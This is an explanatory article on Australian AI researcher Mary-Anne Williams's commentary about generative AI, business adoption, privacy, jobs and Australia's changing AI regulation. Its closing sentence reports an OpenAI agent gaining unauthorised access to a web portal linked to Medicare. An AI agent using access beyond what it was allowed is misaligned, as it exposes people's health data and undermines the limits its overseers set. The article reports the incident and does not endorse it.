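# Mary-Anne Williams's media commentary on generative AI and ChatGPT

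## Who Mary-Anne Williams is and what the public record contains

Mary-Anne Williams is an Australian artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and the first Chief AI Scientist of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender. Until 2026 she held a chair in innovation at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, she has written and spoken, mostly to business audiences, about generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a request. Her topics range from how a small firm might start using it to whether anyone should build machines that outthink all of humanity.

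In October 2023 Williams told a panel audience that Australia should stop trying to regulate AI. In October 2025 she signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on the most advanced form of AI until certain conditions are met. These positions seem hard to reconcile. She may have changed her mind, or she may have been addressing different issues. There is fairly little evidence to settle the question, so the source of each remark matters.

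### Career

Williams took her doctorate in AI at the University of Sydney in 1994. Her UNSW profile also records a 2008 master of laws from Edinburgh in innovation, law and technology, which is relevant to her comments on regulation. Her early projects dealt with what a system should conclude when it has only some of the facts, and how it should decide when those facts change. This was an older kind of AI than ChatGPT, in which researchers write down what a machine knows as explicit statements and rules, so that a person can in principle trace a conclusion back to its grounds.

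She then spent 18 years running the Magic Lab at the University of Technology Sydney, whose work included social robots, which are designed to interact with people. Her doctoral students there and later at UNSW studied how people come to trust a machine, how a robot might persuade a human partner and how to build ethics into a robot's decisions. Others wrote about privacy in shared photographs and AI's effect on employment. Williams was therefore already familiar with trust, privacy and jobs as research subjects when she began talking to executives about them in 2023.

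Her research on explainable AI is the most relevant to her commentary. This field tries to build systems that produce reasons for their outputs that a person can check. In the profile she calls it an urgent problem that AI can now beat humans at prediction but cannot explain its predictions. Without explanations, she says, nobody can demonstrate that an algorithm is safe or fair.

Williams founded the Business AI Lab at UNSW in 2022 and led it until 2026, and from 2022 she was also deputy director of the university's AI Institute. The lab draws on more than 80 academics from across the business school and helps companies, government and civil society use AI. Stanford Law School's *Mary-Anne Williams* page, a speaker's biography from 2025, adds AI safety and human-AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) to her fields, and dates her link with CodeX, Stanford's centre for law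 and computing, to 2009. None of these biographies describes work on building large language models. She has long studied how people and machines make decisions together, and has more authority on that than on what the biggest AI companies will be able to build next.

The bank announced her appointment on 18 May 2026. According to CommBank's *Commonwealth Bank appoints leading AI researcher Professor Mary-Anne Williams* (2026), she would lead a team of researchers in machine learning, responsible AI, AI security and generative AI, and help set the bank's research agenda. Williams said her focus would include "advancing our understanding of the societal implications of AI". Sunny noted in the Reuters report *Commonwealth Bank of Australia names Mary-Anne Williams as chief AI scientist* that the bank gave no starting date, but she was speaking in the role by late July.

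Sunny also listed Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI as the bank's AI collaborators. Only months earlier, Williams had criticised in print the race to build the most capable models, in which Anthropic and OpenAI both compete. The job came after that criticism and everything else she said between 2022 and 2025, so it cannot explain them. But her ties to the bank are older than the job. She had sat on the advisory board of Kit, a Commonwealth Bank company, since 2022, and she lists the bank among her research partners. There is no sign that these ties shaped any particular opinion, but she had business ties of her own when she advised businesses.

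### Language models, agents and superintelligence

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. *AI in engineering*, an article from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE), gives a simplified description in which the program picks the most likely next word, which may not be the most accurate. In practice, it usually draws from among the likely words, which is why the same question can get different answers. The article gives the example of a chatbot naming the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal. The sentence is fluent but false, and the basic procedure doesn't check it against facts.

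Such a model poses a problem for anyone who, like Williams, cares about explanation. Ian Oppermann, then chief data scientist of the New South Wales government, discussed the difficulty in *Responsible AI* (2023), a collection that the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) produced with the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE). He wrote that the networks are so deep and the training data so large that any account of how an output arose "would be largely meaningless". He concluded that a capable and responsible human must make every decision that matters. Williams's research programme rests on the assumption that useful explanations are still worth pursuing.

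An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. A chatbot asked about flights to Perth writes a paragraph, whereas an agent might search for fares, compare them with the traveller's calendar, book a seat and file the receipt, using the result of each step to choose the next. An agent can therefore act on a mistake before anyone has read it. Williams is currently researching how organisations should manage agents, in a project with David Teece of the University of California, Berkeley, that runs from 2026 to 2029.

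Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, usually means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, Williams defines it more strictly, as AI that "surpasses the collective intelligence of humanity" in everything from research to governance. A machine could beat every individual person at every task and still fall short of what billions of people and their institutions manage together, so a ban based on the usual definition would apply earlier than one based on hers.

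OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Earlier language models had been used mostly by researchers and programmers, but anyone with a web browser could try this one, and newsrooms quickly needed people who could explain it. Scharth's (2022) explainer, *The ChatGPT chatbot is blowing people away with its writing skills*, was on the University of Sydney's website by 8 December. Four days later, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, RNZ, interviewed Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW. In its programme note for the *Feature interview* (2022), RNZ wrote that ChatGPT answers questions using "machine learning and pre-programmed scripts", though it does not use pre-programmed scripts.

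Williams joined the public discussion slightly later than these first commentators, and her contributions were aimed more at managers. When UNSW (2023) livestreamed a panel on ChatGPT that February, the speakers were Walsh, Cath Ellis, Lyria Bennett Moses and Sam Kirshner. Kirshner had written an article with Williams the year before on how leaders should weigh the risks of AI.

### The 2019 paper on the AI race

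By then, Williams had already made the argument that runs through her later writing about Australia. *The Artificial Intelligence race* (Williams, 2019) summarises a talk she gave to the country's learned academies in November 2018. She argued that Australia needed to do more than adopt other countries' AI. In her view, whoever leads in the technology shapes it and keeps most of the gains, while a country that merely buys it becomes, in her image, the playing field.

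Her evidence included the 2018–19 federal budget, which set aside A$29.9 million for AI over four years, or about 30 cents per Australian per year. Canada, with 37 million people, had committed C$125 million over five years, or roughly 68 Canadian cents per person per year. This is the most useful comparison in her table of national spending, which mixes defence programmes with civilian research and announcements with budgets. She also counted fewer than 30 Australian AI startups in 2018, compared with 1,394 in the United States and 283 in China.

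Australia ranked low on what it did with AI but high on readiness for it, because people, firms and governments had spent heavily on going digital. Williams thought this readiness could hurt as easily as help, since a country with good digital systems and no AI industry of its own is an excellent market for other countries' products.

She thought Australia should compete on its courts, policy-making, schools and relatively inclusive society, and use them to reduce the risks of AI better than others could. She thought it impossible to catch up by training more engineers than the United States or China. She grouped the risks as economic, privacy, safety, security and social. The first of her four strategies was to "develop and enforce effective policy and governance", which she said would require regulating AI. The others were to spread access to AI's benefits, build it responsibly, and expand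 education.

In the paper, Williams wrote that self-regulation was non-existent and that fear for their reputations had not restrained AI companies, even over live-streamed mass shootings. She argued that corporations were becoming the regulators and that their profit motive disqualified them from that job. In her view, responsible AI would develop only where government provided both incentives and legal constraints. Her 2023 remark about giving up on regulation needs to be read against these views.

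Williams lists "flexible or non-existent regulation" among China's advantages, alongside people, investment and data. If loose rules help a country to lead, strict ones presumably put Australia at some disadvantage, but the paper doesn't estimate how large. It also doesn't really support her claim that being at the forefront is the best way to mitigate the risks. A country at the forefront has more say over how the technology develops, but it also has more to lose by slowing down.

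Williams returned to these arguments after ChatGPT's release, in an essay for the 2023 collection from ATSE and AIML. She wrote that the run of generative AI releases by American companies had exposed Australia's lack of capability, and that concentrating on "safe and responsible" use of foreign technology was not enough without homegrown expertise. She kept the risk categories and the four strategies from 2019, including regulation, and added a list of Australia's "unfair advantages": the rule of law, democratic habits, enthusiasm for new gadgets, strong universities, and a multicultural population.

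Some of these would help more than others. Predictable courts plausibly attract investment. The claim that a diverse population will give Australia diverse training data is less convincing, since the language models that prompted the essay learned mostly from text gathered across the internet, regardless of where their makers lived. In the same volume, eleven professors writing as the Kingston AI Group shared her concern about the shortage of investment. They compared about A$100 million of federal support for business use of AI and quantum technology in the 2023–24 budget with more than A$500 million committed by Canada in 2021, and asked what A$1 billion might do. They may well be right, though professors of AI stand to benefit from more spending on AI research.

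### What survives of the commentary

Williams lists 13 items under "media activity" in her university profile, none later than 2023. Nine of them also appear on the *Mary-Anne Williams* page of UNSW BusinessThink, the business school's own publication, so most of the list is her employer's publishing rather than journalism.

The signed articles are the strongest evidence of what she thinks. They include the 2019 paper, the 2023 essay, the undated BusinessThink article on superintelligence and practical pieces for managers, such as UNSW BusinessThink's *A practical guide to getting started with Business AI*. A few have co-authors, so not every sentence is necessarily hers. Her other article on superintelligence appeared in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. Stuff in South Africa and Asia Times republished that article, which has probably circulated more widely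 than anything else she has written on AI.

The record of her spoken remarks is patchier. There are transcripts of UNSW's *The Business of AI (Episode 3)*, a 2023 podcast on privacy with the lawyer Peter Leonard, and of a session at a 2025 forum called "AI: The Hope and the Hype", printed in *Panel Session 4* (Williams, Harvey and colleagues, 2026). Another speaker at that session was Dan Jermyn of the Commonwealth Bank, which employed her the following year. Most of her other talks appear only as entries on her profile, which give the event and sometimes the topic, but not what she said. The profile lists 45 talks between 2020 and 2025, and the number rose from seven in 2023 to 14 in 2024. Her audiences included hotel investors, insurers, energy companies and the most senior federal public servants.

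Reporters have quoted her surprisingly little. Sunny's story relays the bank's press release. *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026), a trade report on a staff event that July, quotes the visiting MIT academic Renée Richardson Gosline at length but only paraphrases Williams. A paraphrase conveys the gist but is not much help when an argument depends on what someone meant by "regulate".

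The profile lists a 2023 piece called "ChatGPT: Amazing AI Engineering can be Beneficial" but names no outlet, and the piece does not seem to be online. It would be especially useful because it may have been her earliest public judgement of ChatGPT. The title should not count as evidence of her view. It sounds favourable, but "can be" leaves room for conditions, and editors often write titles.

The profile also lists no interviews with Australia's public broadcasters, the ABC and SBS, or with the Guardian, the Australian Financial Review or the Sydney Morning Herald. Such interviews may exist, but none is easy to find elsewhere. In the available record, Williams mostly appears in settings where she chose the subject or shared a stage with friendly company, and she rarely answers a sceptical question.

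## How businesses should adopt AI, and the risks to privacy, trust and jobs

Williams thinks most organisations should already be trying AI, and that they can manage the risks if they plan for them from the start. She has argued this since before ChatGPT came out. Much of her advice concerns predictive AI, which estimates things like what a customer will buy next or when a pump will fail, so it doesn't always apply to programs that write text.

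### The advice to managers

According to BusinessThink's *Steer it*, Williams asked executives at a UNSW forum in 2022 to consider four risks before deploying AI: harm to the labour market from automation, discrimination against some groups, hacking, and mass surveillance. Her 2019 paper also included a safety category.

Williams suggested starting with Australia's eight AI ethics principles, a voluntary federal list from 2019 that covers matters such as fairness, privacy and accountability. She liked that leaders could interpret the principles for themselves. This makes them easy to adopt, but it also means organisations can adopt them without changing anything. At a 2024 workshop, researchers from the University of Technology Sydney pointed to a gap between AI ethics principles and what organisations do in practice (UTS, 2024). At the 2022 session, Stela Solar, then director of the National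 AI Centre, gave more concrete steps. She recommended designing systems with the people they affect, choosing partners who keep to the same standards, and seeking out different perspectives.

Williams also told the forum that people have more than 100 cognitive biases, which end up in the data they collect and the systems they build (BusinessThink, *How leaders should weigh up the risks and rewards of AI*). A bias that looks trivial can then affect a great many people. She recommended experimenting with synthetic data, which a model generates to stand in for real records. BusinessThink went further and wrote that synthetic data removes bias, but it doesn't do so by itself, because the model usually learns from real records and can copy their bias.

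At a 2025 forum whose transcript Williams and colleagues published, Dan Jermyn, the Commonwealth Bank's chief decision officer, described an experiment that showed the limits of simulated data. His team gave a well-known survey on risky choices to 1,000 Australians and to 1,000 simulated Australians played by language models. Both groups gave almost identical answers to the first question. The second question contained a mistake that made the numbers wrong by a factor of a thousand. The real people answered very differently from usual, but the models answered as if nothing had changed, so a company that tested only on the models would have missed how people reacted to the wrong numbers.

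The 2023 advice is still mostly about prediction. BusinessThink's *Three steps for leaders to harness AI-powered decision-making* tells leaders to do the following:

1. Become curious about data. Williams suggests reviewing it daily and inviting people with different perspectives to challenge the analysis.
2. Learn enough about AI to judge its output, through courses, conferences or a mentor.
3. Set principles and governance that cover reliability, fairness, bias and accountability. Williams wants leaders to attend the ethics training themselves.

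Williams gives the example of a retail chief executive who predicts what customers will buy and stocks the shops accordingly. She mentions generative AI only once, to say that it has made learning about AI more urgent. She also argues that AI avoids some human weaknesses, since people judge less consistently when they are tired or hungry. That's true, but a model can also apply an inherited bias consistently, as her own 2022 warning implies.

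Williams says much more about generative AI in her later practical guide, published by UNSW BusinessThink. She suggests chatbots that answer routine questions and pass the hard ones to staff, AI-written marketing, and agents that track projects and allocate resources. She mixes these with predictive systems, such as fraud detection at the Commonwealth Bank and Sydney Water's forecasts of equipment failure. Small firms can rent AI through the cloud or use tools that need no programming. Either way, she wants them to write ethical guidelines and then keep monitoring and auditing the system. The guide lists successes but no failures and gives almost no figures, so a manager can't use it to judge how likely a project is to pay off.

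Ros Harvey, founder of the agricultural technology company The Yield, was blunter at the 2025 forum. She said that CSIRO, the national science agency, puts the failure rate of AI projects at 80%, and others put it at 95%. She blamed unclear goals, unusable data and unprepared staff. Failure rates like these aren't a reason to avoid experiments if the experiments are quick, and Williams writes that a chatbot prototype now takes hours instead of months. In UNSW's *The high cost of waiting for certainty* (2025), Sue Keay, director of UNSW's AI Institute, also told executives that success starts with experiments "and a tolerance for failure".

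But it matters who the failures harm. Williams has criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT before it could tell whether the product was safe, and so testing it on the public. A business that tries a half-tested chatbot on its customers does the same thing on a smaller scale. Her guide recommends learning from prototypes, but it doesn't explain when one is ready for use outside the business.

### Should AI write hospital discharge papers?

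Williams's criticism of OpenAI comes from UNSW's *Privacy and Responsible AI*, her 2023 podcast with the lawyer Peter Leonard and the host Lamont Tang. Leonard also gave the most detailed example in her commentary there. Hospital staff write notes about each patient during the day and later turn them into a discharge summary. Leonard said ChatGPT could produce "a pretty damn good first draft" of that summary.

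To get the draft, someone has to put the patient's notes into ChatGPT. Leonard pointed out that this discloses the patient's record, and that until very recently outsiders had known little about how ChatGPT might keep or reuse such information. He worried less about hallucinations (details a model makes up) because he hoped the health professional would read both the notes and the summary very carefully.

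Nobody on the podcast specified who would be responsible for a mistake, though Leonard's hope relies on the clinician to catch it. BusinessThink's *Protecting your privacy*, the business school's write-up, adds that health professionals must by law keep medical information confidential and need consent to share it. So although the clinician would save some typing, they would carry much of the risk of both a leak and an error.

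In 2023, a careful reader would have had many errors to catch. For *The quality and safety of using generative AI to produce patient-centred discharge instructions*, researchers had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, write instructions for patients from 100 discharge summaries. They found potentially harmful problems caused by the tool in 18% of cases. The tool hallucinated in 6% of cases and introduced new medications in 3%. Writing instructions from a finished summary is a slightly different task from Leonard's, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these rates don't describe current models. The output of better models still needs checking, though, and people may check less carefully when mistakes become rare.

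Leonard's safeguards came from his work on the New South Wales government's AI review committee. He wanted lawyers, ethicists, data scientists and AI experts to examine each proposed use together. They would check the quality of the inputs, set technical, legal and operational controls, and make sure outputs came with warnings that users would understand.

Williams wanted developers to build privacy in from the beginning. She called it "first base" because an organisation that people don't trust can't gather the data it needs. She accepted that many of Leonard's concerns apply to any data in the cloud, but thought generative AI was materially different because it takes in data and uses it to generate more. For a hospital, her advice would presumably mean choosing a system that keeps records under the hospital's control and doesn't train on them. Neither she nor Leonard answered the question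 in BusinessThink's headline with a yes or no.

UNSW's Toby Walsh gave more specific advice in *AI at work*, a 2026 BusinessThink podcast. He said employees often use AI without permission and may be typing in highly confidential data. Since a ban won't remove the demand, he wants employers to provide an approved tool under a contract that controls what the supplier does with the data. That would address much of the privacy problem Leonard described, but it wouldn't address errors.

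The privacy rules are now fairly clear. A spokesperson for Australia's privacy regulator told InSight+ (2026), a news site for doctors, that the Privacy Act covers personal information entered into an AI tool and anything the tool generates or infers. Patients must consent before the tool collects their health information. Accuracy gets less scrutiny. The University of Melbourne's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* criticises the medical regulator for treating scribes, which turn a consultation into written notes, as medical devices only if they give diagnostic advice. An invented detail in a transcript could also affect a diagnosis. A program that drafts discharge summaries would presumably not undergo safety testing either.

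### Explanations and trust

Williams's other main concern on the podcast was contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge a decision. If an AI rejected her loan application, she said, she would want to know why and whether the data was wrong or outdated. She called this "a huge technical challenge" that businesses and governments would have to pay to solve, because it wouldn't happen otherwise. Her concern follows from her research on explainable AI. People have much more reason to trust a system if they can check the grounds for its decisions.

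In the same conversation she urged organisations to judge AI by business results and its impact on society rather than by counting false positives and false negatives. This advice is hard to reconcile with the loan example, because rejecting a creditworthy applicant is one of those errors, and a lender can earn good returns while making many of them.

A story Jermyn told at the 2025 forum supports Williams's view on explanations. The Commonwealth Bank uses self-learning models to predict what each customer is most likely to want to discuss. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the models began to behave oddly, alerts went off, and the bank switched to older models. Customers had in fact changed their habits, and the self-learning models had detected the change first. If their output had included an explanation of the change, the bank might have kept using them instead of switching to inferior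 models.

Other evidence from the forum suggests that explanations aren't always what persuades people to use a system. Salah Sukkarieh, a roboticist at the University of Sydney, had worked with Qantas on a system that planned more efficient flight paths. Some routes looked nothing like those of the previous 20 years, and dispatchers used the new routes only after senior management forced them to. The airline saved 1% or 2% of its fuel on those flights. Sukkarieh also said that operators have more confidence in newer algorithms that show how certain a decision is and how they reached it, which is closer to Williams's view.

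Williams chaired the session and mostly asked questions, including whether people could simply hand work over to AI agents "with some guardrails and a few trip wires" (guardrails are limits meant to keep AI use safe). Jermyn replied that at his bank a human is accountable for every such system and has to explain what happened if it goes wrong. Making a person accountable is easier than building an AI that explains itself, and it gives customers someone to complain to. But that person can't tell a rejected applicant much if nobody knows how the system reached its decision. Asking a language model to explain its answer doesn't settle the matter, since it can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with that answer.

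Employees' trust in AI is a separate problem. UNSW lists a 2024 talk by Williams at SXSW Sydney called "Tackling the Employee AI Trust Gap", but no recording or account of it seems to be public. The title suggests that she thought employees trusted AI too little, which would fit a KPMG finding, cited by UNSW, that Australians are the most apprehensive people in the world about AI. Research that UTS presented the same year may explain this distrust, as Australian workers described feeling like "invisible bystanders" while their employers brought in AI. If that is the cause, consulting employees before buying an AI system would help more than explaining the algorithm to them.

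By July 2026 the Commonwealth Bank was also worried about staff trusting AI too much. Renée Richardson Gosline, the MIT researcher who spoke at its staff event, recommended what CommBank (2026) called "beneficial friction", or points in a task where the software prompts people to think critically. Leonard's clinician needs this protection, but it takes up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

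### Jobs

Williams listed damage to the labour market among AI's risks in 2022, but she has made no public forecast of how many jobs it will destroy. She has more often discussed AI as a tool for managing careers. In a 2023 article on UNSW BusinessThink, she, Andrew Dhaenens and Karin Sanders argued that AI can help employers predict which staff might leave and keep more of them. Her page there also includes a 2021 piece about a machine-learning system that matches workers' skills to new jobs. In 2022 she interviewed Mike Priddis of the company Faethm, who described a dramatic acceleration in automation. The 2021 and 2023 pieces concern predictive systems, and the interview came out before ChatGPT.

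Williams was more direct on the 2023 podcast, when Tang asked what jobs he should recommend to his children. She quoted an adage she loves, that AI won't replace you but someone who can use AI will. She said that if she were starting university she would study ethics and human values, and she expected new work in training AI, security, data and product management, policy and education. She came closest to predicting job losses when she wondered how long image generators could stay interesting once they had put human artists out of business and had no new work to learn from.

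The adage is less comforting than it sounds, because if one employee with AI can do the work of three, the other two still lose their jobs, even if they can use it too. The benefits may also go mainly to people who are already good at their work. Jermyn said the bank's best engineers had become "wildly more productive" with AI, while average ones gained much less. Walsh said the same of programmers in general, and added that weak ones can spend longer fixing the AI's code than they would have spent writing their own.

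Walsh's 2026 podcast also gives some idea of how employment has changed since Williams spoke. He thinks AI could disrupt up to a third of Australian workers by 2030, though disrupted workers may keep their jobs in a changed form. He cited Financial Times charts showing that graduate job adverts in the UK and the US fell 30% over three years, and suspected that Australia's numbers were similar. This is fairly weak evidence about Australia, and adverts also fall for reasons other than AI. Walsh warned that some companies blame AI for layoffs that really result from bad management.

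Walsh's argument about beginners is stronger, and Williams's advice doesn't address it. AI is good at the routine work companies give to new graduates, such as drafting standard contracts, and junior lawyers learn contract law by doing that work. Learning to use AI won't help graduates nobody hires, and companies that stop hiring them will later run short of experienced managers. Walsh suggests that employers may have to pay juniors for work that isn't strictly necessary.

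Since joining the bank, Williams has said little in public about jobs. When she was appointed, CommBank quoted her praising its AI as among the most advanced of any bank. At the July staff event, as Martin paraphrased her, she said that the most valuable uses of AI free staff for higher-value work and don't replace human judgement altogether. She thought AI suited fast data processing but not tasks that need empathy or a deeper grasp of context. In 2023 she had praised ChatGPT for following the context of a conversation, which Siri couldn't do, and for solving reasoning problems. The context she meant in 2023 may have been a chat's earlier sentences, and in 2026 a customer's circumstances. Even so, "fast data processing" is too narrow a description of systems that can write software or take a new employee through payroll, security and safety training.

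Whether staff move to better work also depends on why their employer bought the AI. Harvey told the 2025 forum that AI's biggest value in agriculture was cutting labour costs. When she promised customers extra value instead, their bosses treated it as a reason to cut the customers' budgets. She thought large companies had more room to pursue other benefits, so staff at a bank may have better prospects. Williams responded by describing how universities now teach innovation, and didn't ask what would happen to the farm workers.

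## Journalism, misinformation and the 2023 call to stop regulating AI in Australia

Williams made her remark about regulation on 19 October 2023, during a one-hour panel about the news at SXSW Sydney, a festival of technology and culture. The organisers wanted to explore how AI-generated content was blurring the line between real and fake, and what that meant for publishers and advertisers. SXSW Sydney's programme entry, *The Future of Journalism, Publishing and Truth in the age of AI* (2023), names two other speakers. Yaron Galai co-founded Outbrain, an advertising company that puts recommended links on news sites, and Julian Delany was chief technology officer for data and digital at News Corp Australia, one of the country's biggest news publishers. Tegan Jones, a technology reporter, moderated.

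The session became heated, according to InnovationAus' *‘Out of our depth’*. When someone asked about the need for regulation, Williams said Australia should "stop all efforts" because "first of all, we're out of our depth". She added that the country didn't lead in the technology and hadn't invested in it. InnovationAus reported that she also thought it was too early to grasp AI's true impact on society.

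Her reasons have different implications. A country that lacks experts can train or hire some. But if nobody yet understands how AI will affect society, her argument would count against regulation in every country, not just Australia.

Australia also had very little AI-specific regulation to stop. In 2023 it had voluntary ethics principles and a network to help organisations adopt them, and the government hadn't committed to dedicated AI laws in that term, according to Information Age's *Australia lagging behind on AI regulation*. A spokesperson for Ed Husic, the industry minister, pointed out that copyright, privacy and consumer law already applied to AI, though Williams presumably didn't want to repeal those laws. The main effort under way was a government consultation on "safe and responsible AI".

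### The "unfair advantage" essay

Williams set out her views on Australia's position more fully in her 2023 essay for ATSE and AIML, *Australia’s unfair advantage in the new global wave of AI innovation*. There she agrees with much of what she said on the panel. Australian banks were early investors in AI in the 1980s, she writes, but government, universities and business have all lagged for the last two decades. In the essay's first figure she lists examples under each of her five categories of risk:

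| Group | Risks Williams lists |
|---|---|
| Economic | automation, labour markets, productivity |
| Privacy | surveillance and control, selling data without consent |
| Safety | mistakes, fakes, exploitation |
| Security | malicious AI, cyberattacks, tampering with data |
| Social | diversity, bias, discrimination, democracy |

She doesn't estimate how likely or serious any of these risks are, but she argues that they will slow the adoption of AI, giving Australia time to catch up. Australia may have had less time than she hoped. The payroll company ADP has since found that 44% of Australian workers use AI several times a week, according to *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, a November 2026 news report by Dynamic Business.

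Many of the advantages she names would help Australia regulate AI. She writes that its stable politics and strong legal system are crucial for enforcing AI rules and keeping public trust. She also thinks its politics are less polarised than some other countries' and less exposed to monopolies, so it could offer "a model for inclusive AI regulation" that rests on broad consensus and speeds up innovation. These strengths are hard to reconcile with the idea that Australia is so far out of its depth that it should give up regulating AI.

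The other advantages she sees for Australia are commercial. The country is already strong in finance, medicine and health, where she expects AI to matter most. She adds that the public's fondness for new technology could make Australia an attractive testing ground for AI. She had criticised OpenAI for testing ChatGPT on the public, so she presumably wants some rules for those tests.

She asks for a broad strategy in which Australia would find the gaps in its capabilities, agree on its values, and then pursue the four strategies she proposed in 2019, one of which includes preventing people from using AI to build and abuse power. She wants the country to address all the risks and challenges "simultaneously". She gives no budget or timetable and doesn't name any law she would pass, so a minister would struggle to work out what to do first. But nothing in the essay suggests that regulation should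 wait.

The essay therefore supports the premises of her panel remark but contradicts its conclusion. The conflict is smaller if she was attacking the government's consultation, which would fit her complaint in the essay about the focus on "safe and responsible" AI. She may have been annoyed that ministers were discussing safeguards while spending so little on research, and meant that Australia should stop putting regulation first. She may also have changed her mind, or overstated her case in a heated session. The essay is probably the better guide to her considered view, because she wrote it herself and explained her reasons.

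### Misinformation and the business of news

Williams seems to have said little in public about misinformation, and any comments she made about it on the panel are hard to find. Her essay lists fakes among the safety risks and democracy among the social ones, but she doesn't develop either point.

Her UNSW colleague Toby Walsh has been more specific. In a February 2026 speech to the National Press Club, covered in UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026), he said that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) destroy the distinction between truth and untruth and threaten democracy. He also cited internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showing that 10% of its 2024 revenue, or more than US$16 billion, came from advertisements for scams and banned goods. This suggests that a platform can have a financial reason to tolerate deception, but the figure covers all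 such advertisements, so it doesn't show how much AI has added to the problem.

One proposed remedy is to label what AI produces. Aaron Snoswell, an AI accountability researcher at Queensland University of Technology who had received funding from OpenAI, argued for this in Scimex's *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*, a 2024 collection of expert comments. Labels would help honest publishers show readers which content is AI-generated. According to Albanese (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, extremists and foreign governments already use AI for propaganda and disinformation. Labels would do less to stop them, because people who set out to deceive have no reason to label their fakes.

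A lecture by the journalist Alessandra Galloni, reproduced in radioinfo's *The further news travels from a human reporter, the less people believe* (2026), implies that readers may also distrust accurate news if a machine has handled it. Losing more readers would be hard on publishers. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney wrote in the Centre for Media Transition's *Gen AI and Journalism* (2025) that Australia's news industry was still struggling to survive three years after generative AI had raised hopes of cheaper production.

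For a company like News Corp, regulation also affects whether AI developers must pay for the articles they train on. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in his July 2026 speech that no company should use Australian news to train AI unless the creators of that news have control, including over the price. His government has ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy published work for training without permission. Stopping all work on AI regulation in Australia would have left this dispute to courts and private deals, where a large publisher can protect its interests much better than a freelance reporter can.

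### Walsh's case for regulating and investing

Like Williams, Walsh is unhappy with Australia's spending. He told the Press Club that Canada had invested about six times as much in AI as Australia over the previous five years. Singapore had invested fifteen times as much with less than a quarter of the population, or more than 60 times as much per person. He wants Australia to double its spending on research and development, which was then 1.68% of GDP.

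But Walsh also said, in Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms*, that AI brings new harms that need new laws. He gave the example of deepfake nudes, which Australia had to pass new laws to criminalise. He asked what made Australia so special that it could enjoy AI's benefits without the kind of laws other nations were introducing.

Australia was less isolated than his question implies. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, point out that the United States and Britain had no comprehensive AI law either, and that the European Union was struggling to implement its rules for high-risk AI. But South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, all significant producers of the technology, had passed AI laws.

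Walsh also cited Australia's minimum age for social media as a successful model for AI law. The age limit had been in force for only about two months, so it was too early to say whether it had reduced harm. The law is better evidence that Australia can influence other countries. Albanese said in July that more than 20 nations had introduced or were introducing age limits, which makes it harder to argue that a country must lead in a technology before it can lead in regulating it.

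### The guardrails and their abandonment

After Williams's remark, the government moved towards regulation. In early 2024 ministers released the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, in which they undertook to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses and leave low-risk ones largely alone. In September 2024 Husic proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, covering testing, transparency and accountability. The fourth dealt with testing and monitoring, for example, and the sixth with informing the people who use a system. Husic offered three ways to make them binding:

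- add them to existing laws where needed
- pass a framework law that would adapt existing rules across the economy
- pass a single AI act.

A voluntary safety standard took effect immediately.

Husic argued that more people would use AI if they trusted it. Nicole Gillespie, who studies trust at the University of Queensland, offered some support for this in her comments for Scimex. In her team's 2023 survey, 70% of Australians thought AI regulation was necessary, and three in four said they would be more willing to trust a system if the organisation using it had assurances in place, such as monitoring its accuracy. People don't always do what they say they would in surveys, but the finding fits Williams's view that an organisation needs trust before it can make much progress with AI.

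Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia, told Information Age that protections shouldn't unreasonably hold back innovation. Daswin De Silva, a professor of AI at La Trobe University, expected the guardrails to put off many small and medium-sized firms, and wanted a simpler version that an average organisation could understand. Walsh, who had served on the expert group behind the proposal, welcomed the guardrails but feared they would take too long, noting that the EU had begun work on its AI Act more than five years earlier.

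The mandatory guardrails never became law. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against them and preferred existing laws that apply to any technology. In its National AI Plan that December, the government similarly chose to rely mainly on existing law, monitor AI, and respond to problems as they arose. Greens senator David Shoebridge told a technology conference that it was "shameful" to scrap Husic's project, Startup Daily reported.

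Bello y Villarino and Fraser, both legal researchers, doubted that the old laws would be enough. When a complex system acts partly on its own, it's hard to establish who is liable for damage it causes, and Australian courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. They also noted that the government had dropped the guardrails around the time Donald Trump returned to the White House, and asked whether the policy would change again under another president.

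Australia's 2025 plan came close to what Williams had suggested on the panel. Australia had no general AI law at any point between her remark and Walsh's speech, but by his figures the investment she wanted hadn't followed, and the country still spent far less than Canada or Singapore. The lack of such a law may have helped individual companies, but it wasn't enough to make Australia a leader.

### The return to mandatory rules in 2026

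The government changed course again on 15 July 2026, when Albanese promised mandatory national standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his own department. He said he hoped to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. Much of the detail was about data centres, which would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. He also wanted Australia to design and build AI, not just store data for overseas products, which is close to what Williams had been saying since 2019. Walsh told SBS News that he hoped the government would also fund Australian models, companies and talent.

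In August Parliament appointed a joint committee to examine AI. Its remit included deepfakes, copyright, national security and Australia's own AI capability, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The committee soon had a more urgent matter to consider, a security breach. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a web portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system, but this became public only in September.

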